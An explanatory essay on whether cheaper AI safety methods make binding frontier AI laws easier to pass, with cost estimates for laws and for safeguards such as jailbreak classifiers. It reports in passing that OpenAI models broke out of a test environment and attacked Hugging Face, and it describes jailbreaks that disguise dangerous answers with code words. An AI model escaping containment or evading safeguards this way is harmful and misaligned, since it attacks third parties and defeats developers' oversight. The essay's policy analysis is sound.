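# Cheaper AI Safety Methods and the Politics of Binding AI Rules

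## The argument and its terms

AI safety research is technical work on getting AI systems to behave as their developers and users intend, and on limiting the damage when they do not. Several American states and the European Union have also passed laws that place safety duties on the companies training the most capable models. One argument for the research is that it makes such laws easier to pass and enforce. Safety methods take money and time, and sometimes make products worse. If researchers reduce these burdens, companies lose less by obeying a safety law and so oppose it less strongly.

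An engineer who accepts this argument has a reason to make safety methods cheaper as well as stronger, and some writers on AI governance have urged engineers to choose projects for that reason. A legislator who accepts it might decide to wait to pass binding rules until the methods are cheap, but that conclusion is much more contentious, and the argument does not strictly require it.

### Alignment tax, compliance cost and binding rule

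An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra money, time or computing power, or the loss of performance, that making an AI system safe requires. The term does not refer to a government tax. If the tax is zero, a developer loses nothing by making the system safe and has no reason to release an unsafe one. At the opposite extreme, the system becomes useless if it is made safe, so the developer must choose between an unsafe system and none. Researchers mostly expect real methods to fall between these extremes. A few may have a tax below zero. These negative-cost safety methods make a system safer and also more useful or cheaper.

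Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022). A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, a development tax is the researcher time, computing power and human feedback spent on alignment, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. He also proposed a way to express a performance tax in monetary terms. If the safer model needs T percent more computing power in use to recover the lost performance, the tax is T percent. For example, a model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent.

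A tax stated as a percentage means little unless we know which cost it applies to. Leike considered a future in which AI systems do alignment research. If that research would cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget before any tax, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise it to 11 percent. The same tax on a commercial product's running costs would ruin the product.

Compliance cost is the full burden on a company of obeying a rule, including paperwork, engineering, testing, delay and legal exposure. It overlaps with the alignment tax, but each includes costs that the other does not. A company may take on an alignment tax that no law requires because its customers want a reliable product. Much of compliance, meanwhile, is unrelated to how models are trained, so advances in alignment research would not make it cheaper. For example, California's 2025 frontier AI law requires developers to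 post a workplace notice of legal rights for staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, and those staff must acknowledge it every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025).

AI companies can also be sued under laws that weren't written for AI. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and of violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both far older than any frontier AI bill. Better containment would presumably have reduced OpenAI's legal exposure even if California had never passed an AI safety law.

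A binding rule is a legal duty backed by penalties, as opposed to a voluntary commitment. California's law blurs this distinction by letting a large developer write its own safety framework and then making the developer liable for failing to follow it. This gives the developer some control over its compliance costs and some reason to promise little.

### Paying the tax and reducing it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two ways of dealing with an alignment tax. One is to get the relevant actors to accept it, either by persuading them one at a time or by coordinating a whole group to accept it together. The other is to reduce it, which researchers can do by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers use anyway.

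Leike argued that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a significant tax unless someone enforces common standards on all of them. He thought even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He added that the products differed in other ways, so the case is suggestive at best.

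If a law requires competing companies to use the same safety method, none of them loses customers to another that skips it. They still have to pay for the method, and they can still lose customers to developers the law doesn't cover.

The political argument is that reducing the tax makes it easier to require everyone to pay it, which joins Christiano's two approaches. As an invented example, suppose a safety method adds 10 percent to the cost of running a model, while the benefit to the company, in customer trust and avoided embarrassment, is worth 3 percent. The company will not adopt the method voluntarily. Suppose also that legislators will overrule industry opposition only if the added cost is 6 percent or less. At 10 percent, nobody adopts the method and no law requires it. If researchers bring the cost down to 5 percent, a law can pass, and it would change what the company does, because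 the company would not have adopted the method voluntarily. At 2 percent, the company adopts the method without a law, and it becomes harder to say what a law would add.

On these figures, the argument is strongest between 3 and 6 percent. Only evidence can settle how wide the range really is and whether it includes any important safety method. The figures also rest on the assumption that legislators respond to cost at all.

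Christiano himself has described another way technical practice could lead to law, one that does not depend on price. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) discusses policies in which a developer publishes the dangerous capabilities that would oblige it to add protections or pause. He did not think these voluntary policies could replace regulation, since some companies would never adopt them and oversight would be weak. But he expected them to make regulation easier by giving lawmakers information about existing practice and developing the procedures a regulator would need. He noted that he was not a policy expert. One reader objected in the comments that writing a company's own framework into law would invite regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the regulated industry. The same worry applies to the cost argument, since an industry may stop opposing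 a rule because the rule has become harmless.

### The six premises

Written out in full, the political argument depends on six claims.

1. Safety methods are a significant share of what a rule costs. If reporting, legal work and delay make up most of the bill, cheaper methods barely change it.
2. That cost is a main reason companies oppose rules. They may care more about liability, or about which government gets to regulate them.
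3. Weaker opposition changes whether binding rules pass. A bill can also succeed or fail because of a governor's own judgment, public opinion or a recent accident.
4. Cheaper methods make rules easier to enforce. This includes cheaper evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and cheaper audits, in which an outside party checks whether a developer meets its duties.
5. Reducing costs first does better than legislating first. The rival strategy is a technology-forcing rule, which demands a result that existing technology cannot yet deliver at acceptable cost and sets a deadline for it.
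6. A law still adds something once the methods are cheap. Otherwise the research may have made AI safer, but it did so without any help from politics.

The effect shrinks at each step from premise 1 to premise 3, so a large technical success could have a small political effect. If safety methods account for a fifth of compliance cost and researchers halve the cost of those methods, total compliance cost falls by a tenth. Opposition then falls only to the extent that cost was driving it, and the odds of a law change only to the extent that opposition was blocking it. The industry is also divided. When California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, OpenAI supported both and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

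Premise 4, on enforcement, can hold even if the chain fails. The weaker the penalties for breaking a rule, the more compliance depends on the rule being cheap to follow. California caps the penalty under its frontier law at $1 million per violation, and the heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue. A company that considered only the fine would have little reason to spend $10 million to avoid one violation, but it would clearly have reason to spend $100,000. This overstates the temptation to break the rule, because repeated violations and damage to reputation add to the cost.

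Premise 5, on the order of events, matters mainly to someone who would delay a law. Researchers can work on cheaper methods while a legislature debates, and the other premises give the legislature no reason to wait. Premise 6 is in tension with premise 3, because the fall in cost that reduces opposition also brings companies closer to adopting the method even without a law.

### The laws as of December 2026

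Most of these laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law sets its own threshold of training computation, spending or revenue, above which the duties begin. Training computation is usually counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and the total is a measure of the model's scale.

- California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, as reported by Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and it never took effect.
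- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.
- California's SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for AI auditors, and Assembly Bill 1405 bars unregistered auditors from selling AI compliance audits from January 1, 2029. Newsom signed both on September 9, 2026, and, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither obliges a developer to get an audit.
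- New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and extra duties above $500 million in revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) noted, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.
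- Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws and adds independent audits of compliance. It takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.
- The European Union's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which requires documentation from their providers and, for the most capable models, evaluation and risk reduction. Under the Act's original timetable the duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

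Differences between the state laws add to developers' costs. A developer with customers in New York and California must meet a 72-hour deadline in New York and a 15-day deadline in California, and Illinois will also require an audit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the expert group that Newsom convened in the month he vetoed SB 1047, calls harmonization between jurisdictions critical to reducing compliance burdens. Lawmakers could make that saving without any progress in safety methods.

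SB 53 passed after the more expensive SB 1047 had failed. For the political argument, this is some evidence that lower cost helps a bill pass, but almost none that cheaper safety methods do, because California made the rule cheaper mostly by requiring less. SB 1047 would have imposed safeguards on developers and on the providers of their computing power, under a new state board, according to the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Amendments narrowed it further during the session, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and giving developers below $500 million in revenue a lighter transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate approved the amended bill by 29 votes to 8.

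California may soon add to its requirements again. In November 2026 Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations for mandatory independent testing, state safety standards and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). They have no legal force unless the legislature, due back on December 7, acts on them. Congress could also pass a national law that displaces state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the California plan, has heard from people in Washington that this is very unlikely in the current session (*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). He sees a court challenge as the bigger risk to California's rules.

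## What complying with a frontier AI rule costs

Complying with a frontier AI law can impose up to five kinds of cost on a developer: administrative work, testing and engineering, delay before release, legal exposure, and the expected cost of stricter rules later. Better safety methods mainly reduce the cost of testing and engineering, and sometimes the costs of delay and legal exposure. Premise 1 therefore depends on how much each of the five contributes to the total. Most published estimates include only administrative work and testing.

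### Five kinds of cost

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) follows the OECD in separating administrative costs, such as paperwork, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product. It adds opportunity cost, the difference between what a company earns on the resources it spends on compliance and what they would have earned in their best use.

Administrative work is mostly writing and filing. Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer must register with a new state office, publish a safety framework, submit quarterly summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and renew its declaration at least every two years, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). It must also pay a share of the regulator's costs, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. Better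 methods for training or testing models remove none of these duties. AI tools may do much of the writing, as O'Keefe and Frazier expect, but these tools are not safety methods. The California, New York and Illinois laws use similar definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a developer can probably reuse much of its work from one state in the others.

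Testing and engineering include evaluations for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse, and protection of the model's trained parameters from theft. Safety research can reduce the cost of this work more directly than it can reduce other compliance costs. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over many evaluations, much of cybersecurity, and red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws by attacking a model. Data centers would still need human guards. Only the extra work a rule requires counts toward its cost, so requiring a test that a company would have run anyway adds nothing.

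While a finished model waits for release, the company loses the revenue it would have earned. A better safety method shortens the wait only if testing is causing the delay. RAISE requires a transparency report by the time a model is deployed, according to the National Law Review's compliance guide, so a developer can prepare it while other work continues. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a much more severe interruption that didn't come from a frontier safety law. In June 2026, a federal export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was so complex that Anthropic suspended the models for every customer. Better safeguards might have prevented the alleged vulnerability that led to the order, but they wouldn't have made it easier to comply with.

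Legal exposure means fines, lawsuits and uncertainty about what the law requires. The state fines are now small. New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with a computing cost of $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million, compared with the $1 million cap in SB 53.

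The European Union's maximum fines are higher. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, put the AI Act's top fine, which is for banned uses of AI, at €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A better safety method makes a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI less likely, but it does much less to prevent a late report or a badly worded framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it is still legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework under SB 53.

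A company may also oppose a mild law because it expects, with some reason, a harsher one to follow. The California State Assembly considered a version of SB 53 with annual outside audits, but the final law left them out. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that Illinois then required such audits starting on January 1, 2028. According to Infobae, New York's governor is already studying emergency shutdown mechanisms, although RAISE has yet to take effect. But legislators have also weakened rules, as the lower penalties show.

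Safety research could raise or lower this expected cost. Fewer accidents mean less public pressure for harsh rules, but a cheap method also makes a demanding rule easier to justify. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act would have required developers to take the "generally acknowledged state of the art" into account, and under such wording a new method can raise the standard for everyone.

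### The Future Society's estimate of 2023

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, estimated the cost of complying with the Parliament's draft, known as Article 28b, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the final text. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) used that draft because it placed the heaviest duties on general-purpose models of any proposal then under discussion. The memo first estimated the total investment behind a model, counting chips, other hardware, energy and a year of staffing, and then added up the extra costs of compliance.

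| | Model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP | Model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | about €0.8 million | about €1.4 million |
| Total investment | about €61 million | about €1,993 million |
| Compliance share | 1.34% | 0.07% |

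For the smaller model, the memo's estimate included five extra full-time staff for three months of internal evaluation, at San Francisco salaries. The estimated time increased by a third with each tenfold increase in training computation. The estimate also included outside experts at $3,000 a day, for ten days in each month of evaluation. It put the chance of failing and needing a second outside evaluation at 10 percent for the smaller model and 90 percent for the larger one. The memo adapted its figures for documentation and quality management from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment.

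Investment is about 33 times as high for the larger model as for the smaller one, while compliance cost is less than twice as high. Compliance is therefore a very small share of investment in the larger model more because of the price of chips than because of anything in the law.

The Future Society called its calculations back-of-the-envelope and used them to argue for stricter duties. Several of its assumptions were cautious, including those about salaries and repeated evaluations, and it reasonably left out red-teaming that developers already did. But it also left out legal exposure and lost revenue. The larger model in its memo needs more than five months of internal evaluation, for which the memo counts only salaries. If this delayed the release by even part of that time, the lost revenue could easily exceed €1.4 million.

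The estimate is of limited use as a guide to today's laws. The final AI Act replaced Article 28b with different duties, and in December 2023 the memo found no private model at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold now used in both California and New York.

Yew and colleagues cite a much higher estimate for the same Act, an overhead of up to 17 percent of development cost, and up to €400,000 for some systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both numbers. The 17 percent comes from a study done in 2021, when the proposed Act had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. The two sets of estimates conflict less than they seem to, because €400,000 would be a large expense for a small product but is less than 0.1 percent of the €457 million that The Future Society estimated for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

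### Scott Alexander's one percent and Rohit Krishnan's reply

In late 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander made a rougher estimate that did include delay. His Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* covers SB 53, RAISE and a federal proposal, whose requirements he describes as relatively cheap. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test frontier models, have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work at higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most about a thousandth to that cost.

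Alexander then asked people who worked at AI companies whether this estimate seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total ten times his, or about 1 percent of training cost. For the next round of demands, which he expected to be outside audits and chips that report their location, he added "maybe another 1%." He concluded that a developer able to train a model 10 times the size of China's best could still train one about 9.8 times the size.

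Nobody has checked these figures against a company's accounts. The tenfold factor, which raises the estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, is based on informal conversations with an unstated number of people. Alexander considered that he might be wrong by a factor of ten.

Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of the essay's points but rejected its conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on his blog Strange Loop Canon, he argued that the 1 or 2 percent figure holds only if a company can keep safety work separate from everything else it does, which no organization can do. Evaluators need time from engineers, and decisions wait for approval. He argued that this "coordination friction" slows the whole organization. His example was Facebook, where he put the legal department at around 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but thought the strain on the business far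 exceeded that share.

Alexander replied in the comments that his estimate already included the friction. He had multiplied by ten to account for the same complexity, staff and delay, so adding friction again would count it twice. Krishnan answered that he was happy to accept 1 to 2 percent as an insider's view of the extra cost, but he disagreed about the kind of burden. Alexander treated friction as a tax, while Krishnan treated it as a limit on how fast a company can move, which more money does not remove.

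Alexander seems to be right about the double counting, at least for costs that show up in the budget of a training run. Krishnan's point about speed still holds, because a slower company also starts its next model later. Suppose a company releases four models a year and each waits two weeks for safety approval. If work on the next model stops during the wait, the company loses eight weeks, or 15 percent of the year, but if the engineers begin the next model while the evaluators finish, it may lose almost nothing. The actual delay depends on how the company organizes its work, and neither writer had evidence on that.

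The Facebook example is also inconclusive, because Krishnan didn't measure the strain and acknowledged that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth it. Nuclear regulation is a better example of rules whose costs spread. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality requirements account for 23 percent of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41 percent of the cost of steel. But nuclear regulators set detailed standards for components, while SB 53, according to the California State Assembly, prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose.

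Krishnan also thinks a lot of AI safety work is ordinary engineering that companies would call "product," such as making a model do what users ask. This weakens his own case, because if he is right, companies would do that work without a law, and a law requiring it would slow them very little.

Neither position gives much support to premise 1. By Alexander's figures, testing for a $25 billion training run costs $25 million, and total compliance costs $250 million. Halving the cost of testing would save the company 5 percent of that total. If Krishnan is right that friction is larger still, the saving is an even smaller share. A new method would help much more if it also removed friction, for example by letting engineers run a safety test without waiting for another team.

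### Estimates for the newer laws

Legislators passed the current state laws with little public evidence of what they would cost developers. In California, a legislative fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing the bill's whistleblower protections. No official figure for developers' costs seems to be available.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, asked leading language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart 2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be. The version of the bill he used required regular outside audits, which the final law does not.

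His hours probably include little testing. The Future Society's five people working for three months would spend about 2,600 hours on the internal evaluation of a single model, almost as much as his highest figure for a year of compliance, 2,810 hours. His range is still useful as an estimate of what the paperwork costs. At $395 an hour, the highest market rate in his other work on AI bills, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million, or about 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above RAISE's $500 million revenue threshold.

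The Biden administration proposed a federal rule similar to New York's quarterly filings, and officials and industry groups disagreed about how many hours compliance would take. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that the Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Industry groups told the department that this was far too low. Rinehart also used three language models to estimate the first-year hours, and got 280, 380 and 1,140. He cites a federal review of 200 official paperwork estimates, which found that some were far too high and others far too low.

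The costs of complying with SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models are even harder to estimate. The Code gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and the European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant to only a few providers. The chapter's drafters assumed about 5 to 15, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. So only a few companies know what compliance costs, and they have some incentive to give high figures while legislators are still deciding. Illinois's audits will not begin until 2028, so their actual cost isn't known yet.

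### An invented ledger

Without real accounts, an example with invented numbers can still show what the cost of complying depends on. Suppose a developer has revenue of $40 billion a year, or about $1.54 billion every two weeks. A safety rule requires $50 million of extra testing and delays a new model by two weeks, during which the developer loses 10 percent of its revenue, or about $154 million. The developer also expects $50 million in liability, equivalent to about a 4 percent chance of a European fine at the maximum of 3 percent of revenue, which is $1.2 billion for this company.

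| Cost in $ millions | At the start | Testing cost halved | Delay halved | Both halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Delay | 154 | 154 | 77 | 77 |
| Expected liability | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 254 | 229 | 177 | 152 |
| Reduction | | 10% | 30% | 40% |

The ledger leaves out administrative work, which would add only about $1 million based on Rinehart's figures for hours. It also leaves out the cost of any stricter rules adopted later, because nobody has a sound basis for estimating what they would cost.

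Each day of delay costs this developer about $11 million, so a five-day delay costs more than the testing budget. These figures depend heavily on the 10 percent assumption. Customers can keep using the existing model while they wait, and much of the revenue may be postponed rather than lost. If the developer loses 1 percent instead, the delay costs $15 million and the total falls to $115 million. Halving the testing cost then saves 22 percent of the total, compared with 7 percent for halving the delay.

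If a disclosure law caused no delay, a company would pay only $50 million for testing and $50 million for liability. Testing would then be half of the total, which is the most favorable case for premise 1. But the $100 million total would be only 0.25 percent of revenue, so the company would have less reason to fight the law over cost. The two-week delay is more realistic under a stricter rule, such as the mandatory independent testing that California's expert panel has recommended.

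Testing cost and delay can also fall together. If a new method is cheaper because it takes half the time, and the release is waiting for the results, the developer saves the full 40 percent. If it is cheaper only because it needs less computing power, the wait may not change. A faster method can be worth a higher price. If a test costs $100 million instead of $50 million but cuts the delay from two weeks to one, the total falls from $254 million to $227 million. The alignment tax still doubles if it is measured only by the price of the test.

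## What safety methods cost, and which ones improve the product

Researchers commonly measure an alignment tax by comparing a model's benchmark scores with and without the safety method, counting the extra computation for each query, counting the harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, or adding up staff time. A method with almost no tax by one measure can have a large tax by another.

Anthropic, for example, screens requests to Claude Fable 5 with smaller AI systems called classifiers. At launch, these diverted most requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once using Opus 4.8's answers to the diverted questions and once counting those questions as failures. On a broad index of useful tasks, the score fell from 75.14 percent with Opus 4.8's answers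 to 74.92 percent without them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. Most users would have noticed very little difference, but biologists lost access to much of what Fable 5 could do.

Staff time is harder to see from outside. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on this problem in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. Nobody has quantified the opportunity cost.

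### A tax that varies with capability

The tax can also change as a technology becomes more powerful. *Safety tax functions* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) defines the safety tax as S divided by C, where C is the total investment in capability and S is the total investment in safety needed to keep the risk acceptable at that level. If developers have spent $100 billion on capability and need $10 billion of safety work, the tax is 10 percent. This ratio includes research as well as running costs, so it isn't comparable with the overhead of a single safeguard.

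Some safety problems have a solution that costs little to apply once someone finds it. Builders can use the same fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings, so S levels off while C keeps growing. In computer security, each advance opens new routes for attack, so S keeps rising. Most real problems combine both patterns. Cotton-Barratt guesses that whether companies and governments can coordinate to pay the tax depends most on the height of its peak, then on how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax finally settles.

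Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects the tax for preventing an existential catastrophe to be low at first, peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, and then fall. A system about as capable as a human would struggle to build an independent base of power or to hide inside an AI company that was looking for it. A more capable system might manage either while researchers were still learning how to supervise it. He thinks that by the time much stronger systems arrive, researchers and their AI tools will probably have worked out most of the theory.

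He is not very confident in this picture, which he supports with argument but no measurements. If it is roughly right, a company could accept a safety rule at today's cost and fight the same rule a few years later. Low figures for current methods would then be poor evidence about the cost of a law meant to last.

### Training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. Alignment researchers developed the technique, and every leading AI company now uses some version of it.

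In early results, the effect of RLHF on capabilities depended on model size. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes Anthropic's 2022 study, in which models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost capabilities after RLHF, while larger models gained them. Current frontier models are far above that size. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* also cites 2023 work by Lin and colleagues, who averaged a model's parameters from before and after RLHF and so kept more of its original abilities. The need for this repair is evidence that the alignment tax was real for some models.

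Ordinary users benefit most from RLHF, because a model without it continues whatever text it receives, which is seldom what they want. But it is less clear that the safety part of the training produces this benefit. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* pointed out that the people rating answers reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and doubted that a model would get any worse if they rewarded only helpfulness, but offered no experimental evidence. Developers can separate the two. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) used a "helpful-only" model, trained without the harmlessness part, to write examples of dangerous material. A safety tax should be measured against a model like that one rather than a model without RLHF, which nobody could sell.

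The same problem affects claims about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *The case for a negative alignment tax* calls OpenAI's o1 the strongest evidence that rewarding each step of the reasoning improves safety and capability together, and mentions a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to misuse. Another commenter replied that it is unclear from OpenAI's documentation whether o1 was trained this way. Even if it was, rewarding correct steps is different from teaching a model to refuse. Refusal training could still make the model less capable, for instance if it learned to cut its reasoning short on harmless problems too. A researcher could detect this by testing the same model on mathematics before and after refusal training.

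### Screening inputs and outputs

The best-documented costs are those of classifiers that block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic began with a "constitution," a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. They had a language model write examples of both, then trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the main model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

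In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. They added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary requests refused. The refusal figure is uncertain, since *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement, describes the increase as not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to only 19. The strongest evidence of protection comes from a different test, in which people spent over 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype that refused many more requests than this version.

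A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor. Attackers had learned to disguise dangerous answers with code words, so the researchers first replaced the old pair of classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. This took 50 percent more compute. They then offset the increase with a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier.

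The final version of the cascade uses roughly an eighth of the compute of the first. Suppose the better classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In the first cascade, a classifier about a third of its size read all the traffic and passed on about 10 percent, for a total of 0.33 plus 0.10, or 0.43 units. In the final version, a linear probe does the first check by taking a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer. For one open model, the researchers estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on 5.5 percent of traffic, so the total is about 0.055 units.

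Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add roughly 1 percent to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. They would add a larger percentage to a model that needed less computation. Some of the saving came from a newer underlying model and more efficient software rather than from safety research. Those two changes had already cut the computation for the better classifier to a third.

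The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87 percent, from 0.38 percent in 2025 to 0.05 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073 percent for the previous generation in production, and the fall from that figure is only about a third. Two of their designs that needed more computation refused fewer requests than the final one did. The evidence on protection is encouraging but not conclusive, since testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and would have found three or four at the previous generation's rate.

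Google achieved similar savings with the same kind of design. According to *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that reviews how AI companies screen traffic, Google's probe passes about 8 percent of traffic to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination performs better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 software for recognizing objects in images, so researchers only had to adapt it.

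These savings are large enough to matter for premise 1. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on running its models, an overhead of 23.7 percent would cost $2.37 billion a year, and an overhead of 1 percent would cost $100 million. Even the lower figure is twice the $50 million testing budget in the invented ledger above. If a rule requires safeguards on every query, or if a developer promises them in a framework that California then holds it to, running the method could account for most of the cost of compliance. Once the overhead has fallen from 23.7 to 1 percent, however, further improvements can save little computation.

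### Refusals after a jump in capability

Computation fell, but refusals rose again with Fable 5. Anthropic judged the model capable enough in biology and cybersecurity to seriously help attackers, and deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. This isn't directly comparable with 0.05 percent of queries, since one session can contain many queries, but the new classifiers clearly caught a much wider range of requests. Anthropic charged the same price for Fable 5 as for Mythos 5, the restricted version with some safeguards lifted, so this part of the tax fell on Fable 5 users as lost answers.

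Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Anthropic chose not to wait, accepting what Jan Leike calls a performance tax to avoid a time-to-deployment tax. It then spent several weeks rewriting the biology constitution with outside experts and retraining the classifier, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85 percent in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less from the change than people asking about their lab results.

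In September, Fable 5.1 brought a similar improvement in cybersecurity, with 60 percent fewer false alarms according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Some of that drop may come from a looser rule that lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5. On a small scale, this resembles the curve Cotton-Barratt describes, in which the tax jumps when a dangerous capability appears, falls as researchers refine the safeguard, and may rise again with the next model.

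Refusals also have a commercial cost that no benchmark measures. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. Newer kinds of monitoring can also be expensive to run. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI now checks all of outside customers' tool use with GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior and describes the computing cost as significant.

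### Filtering training data and protecting weights

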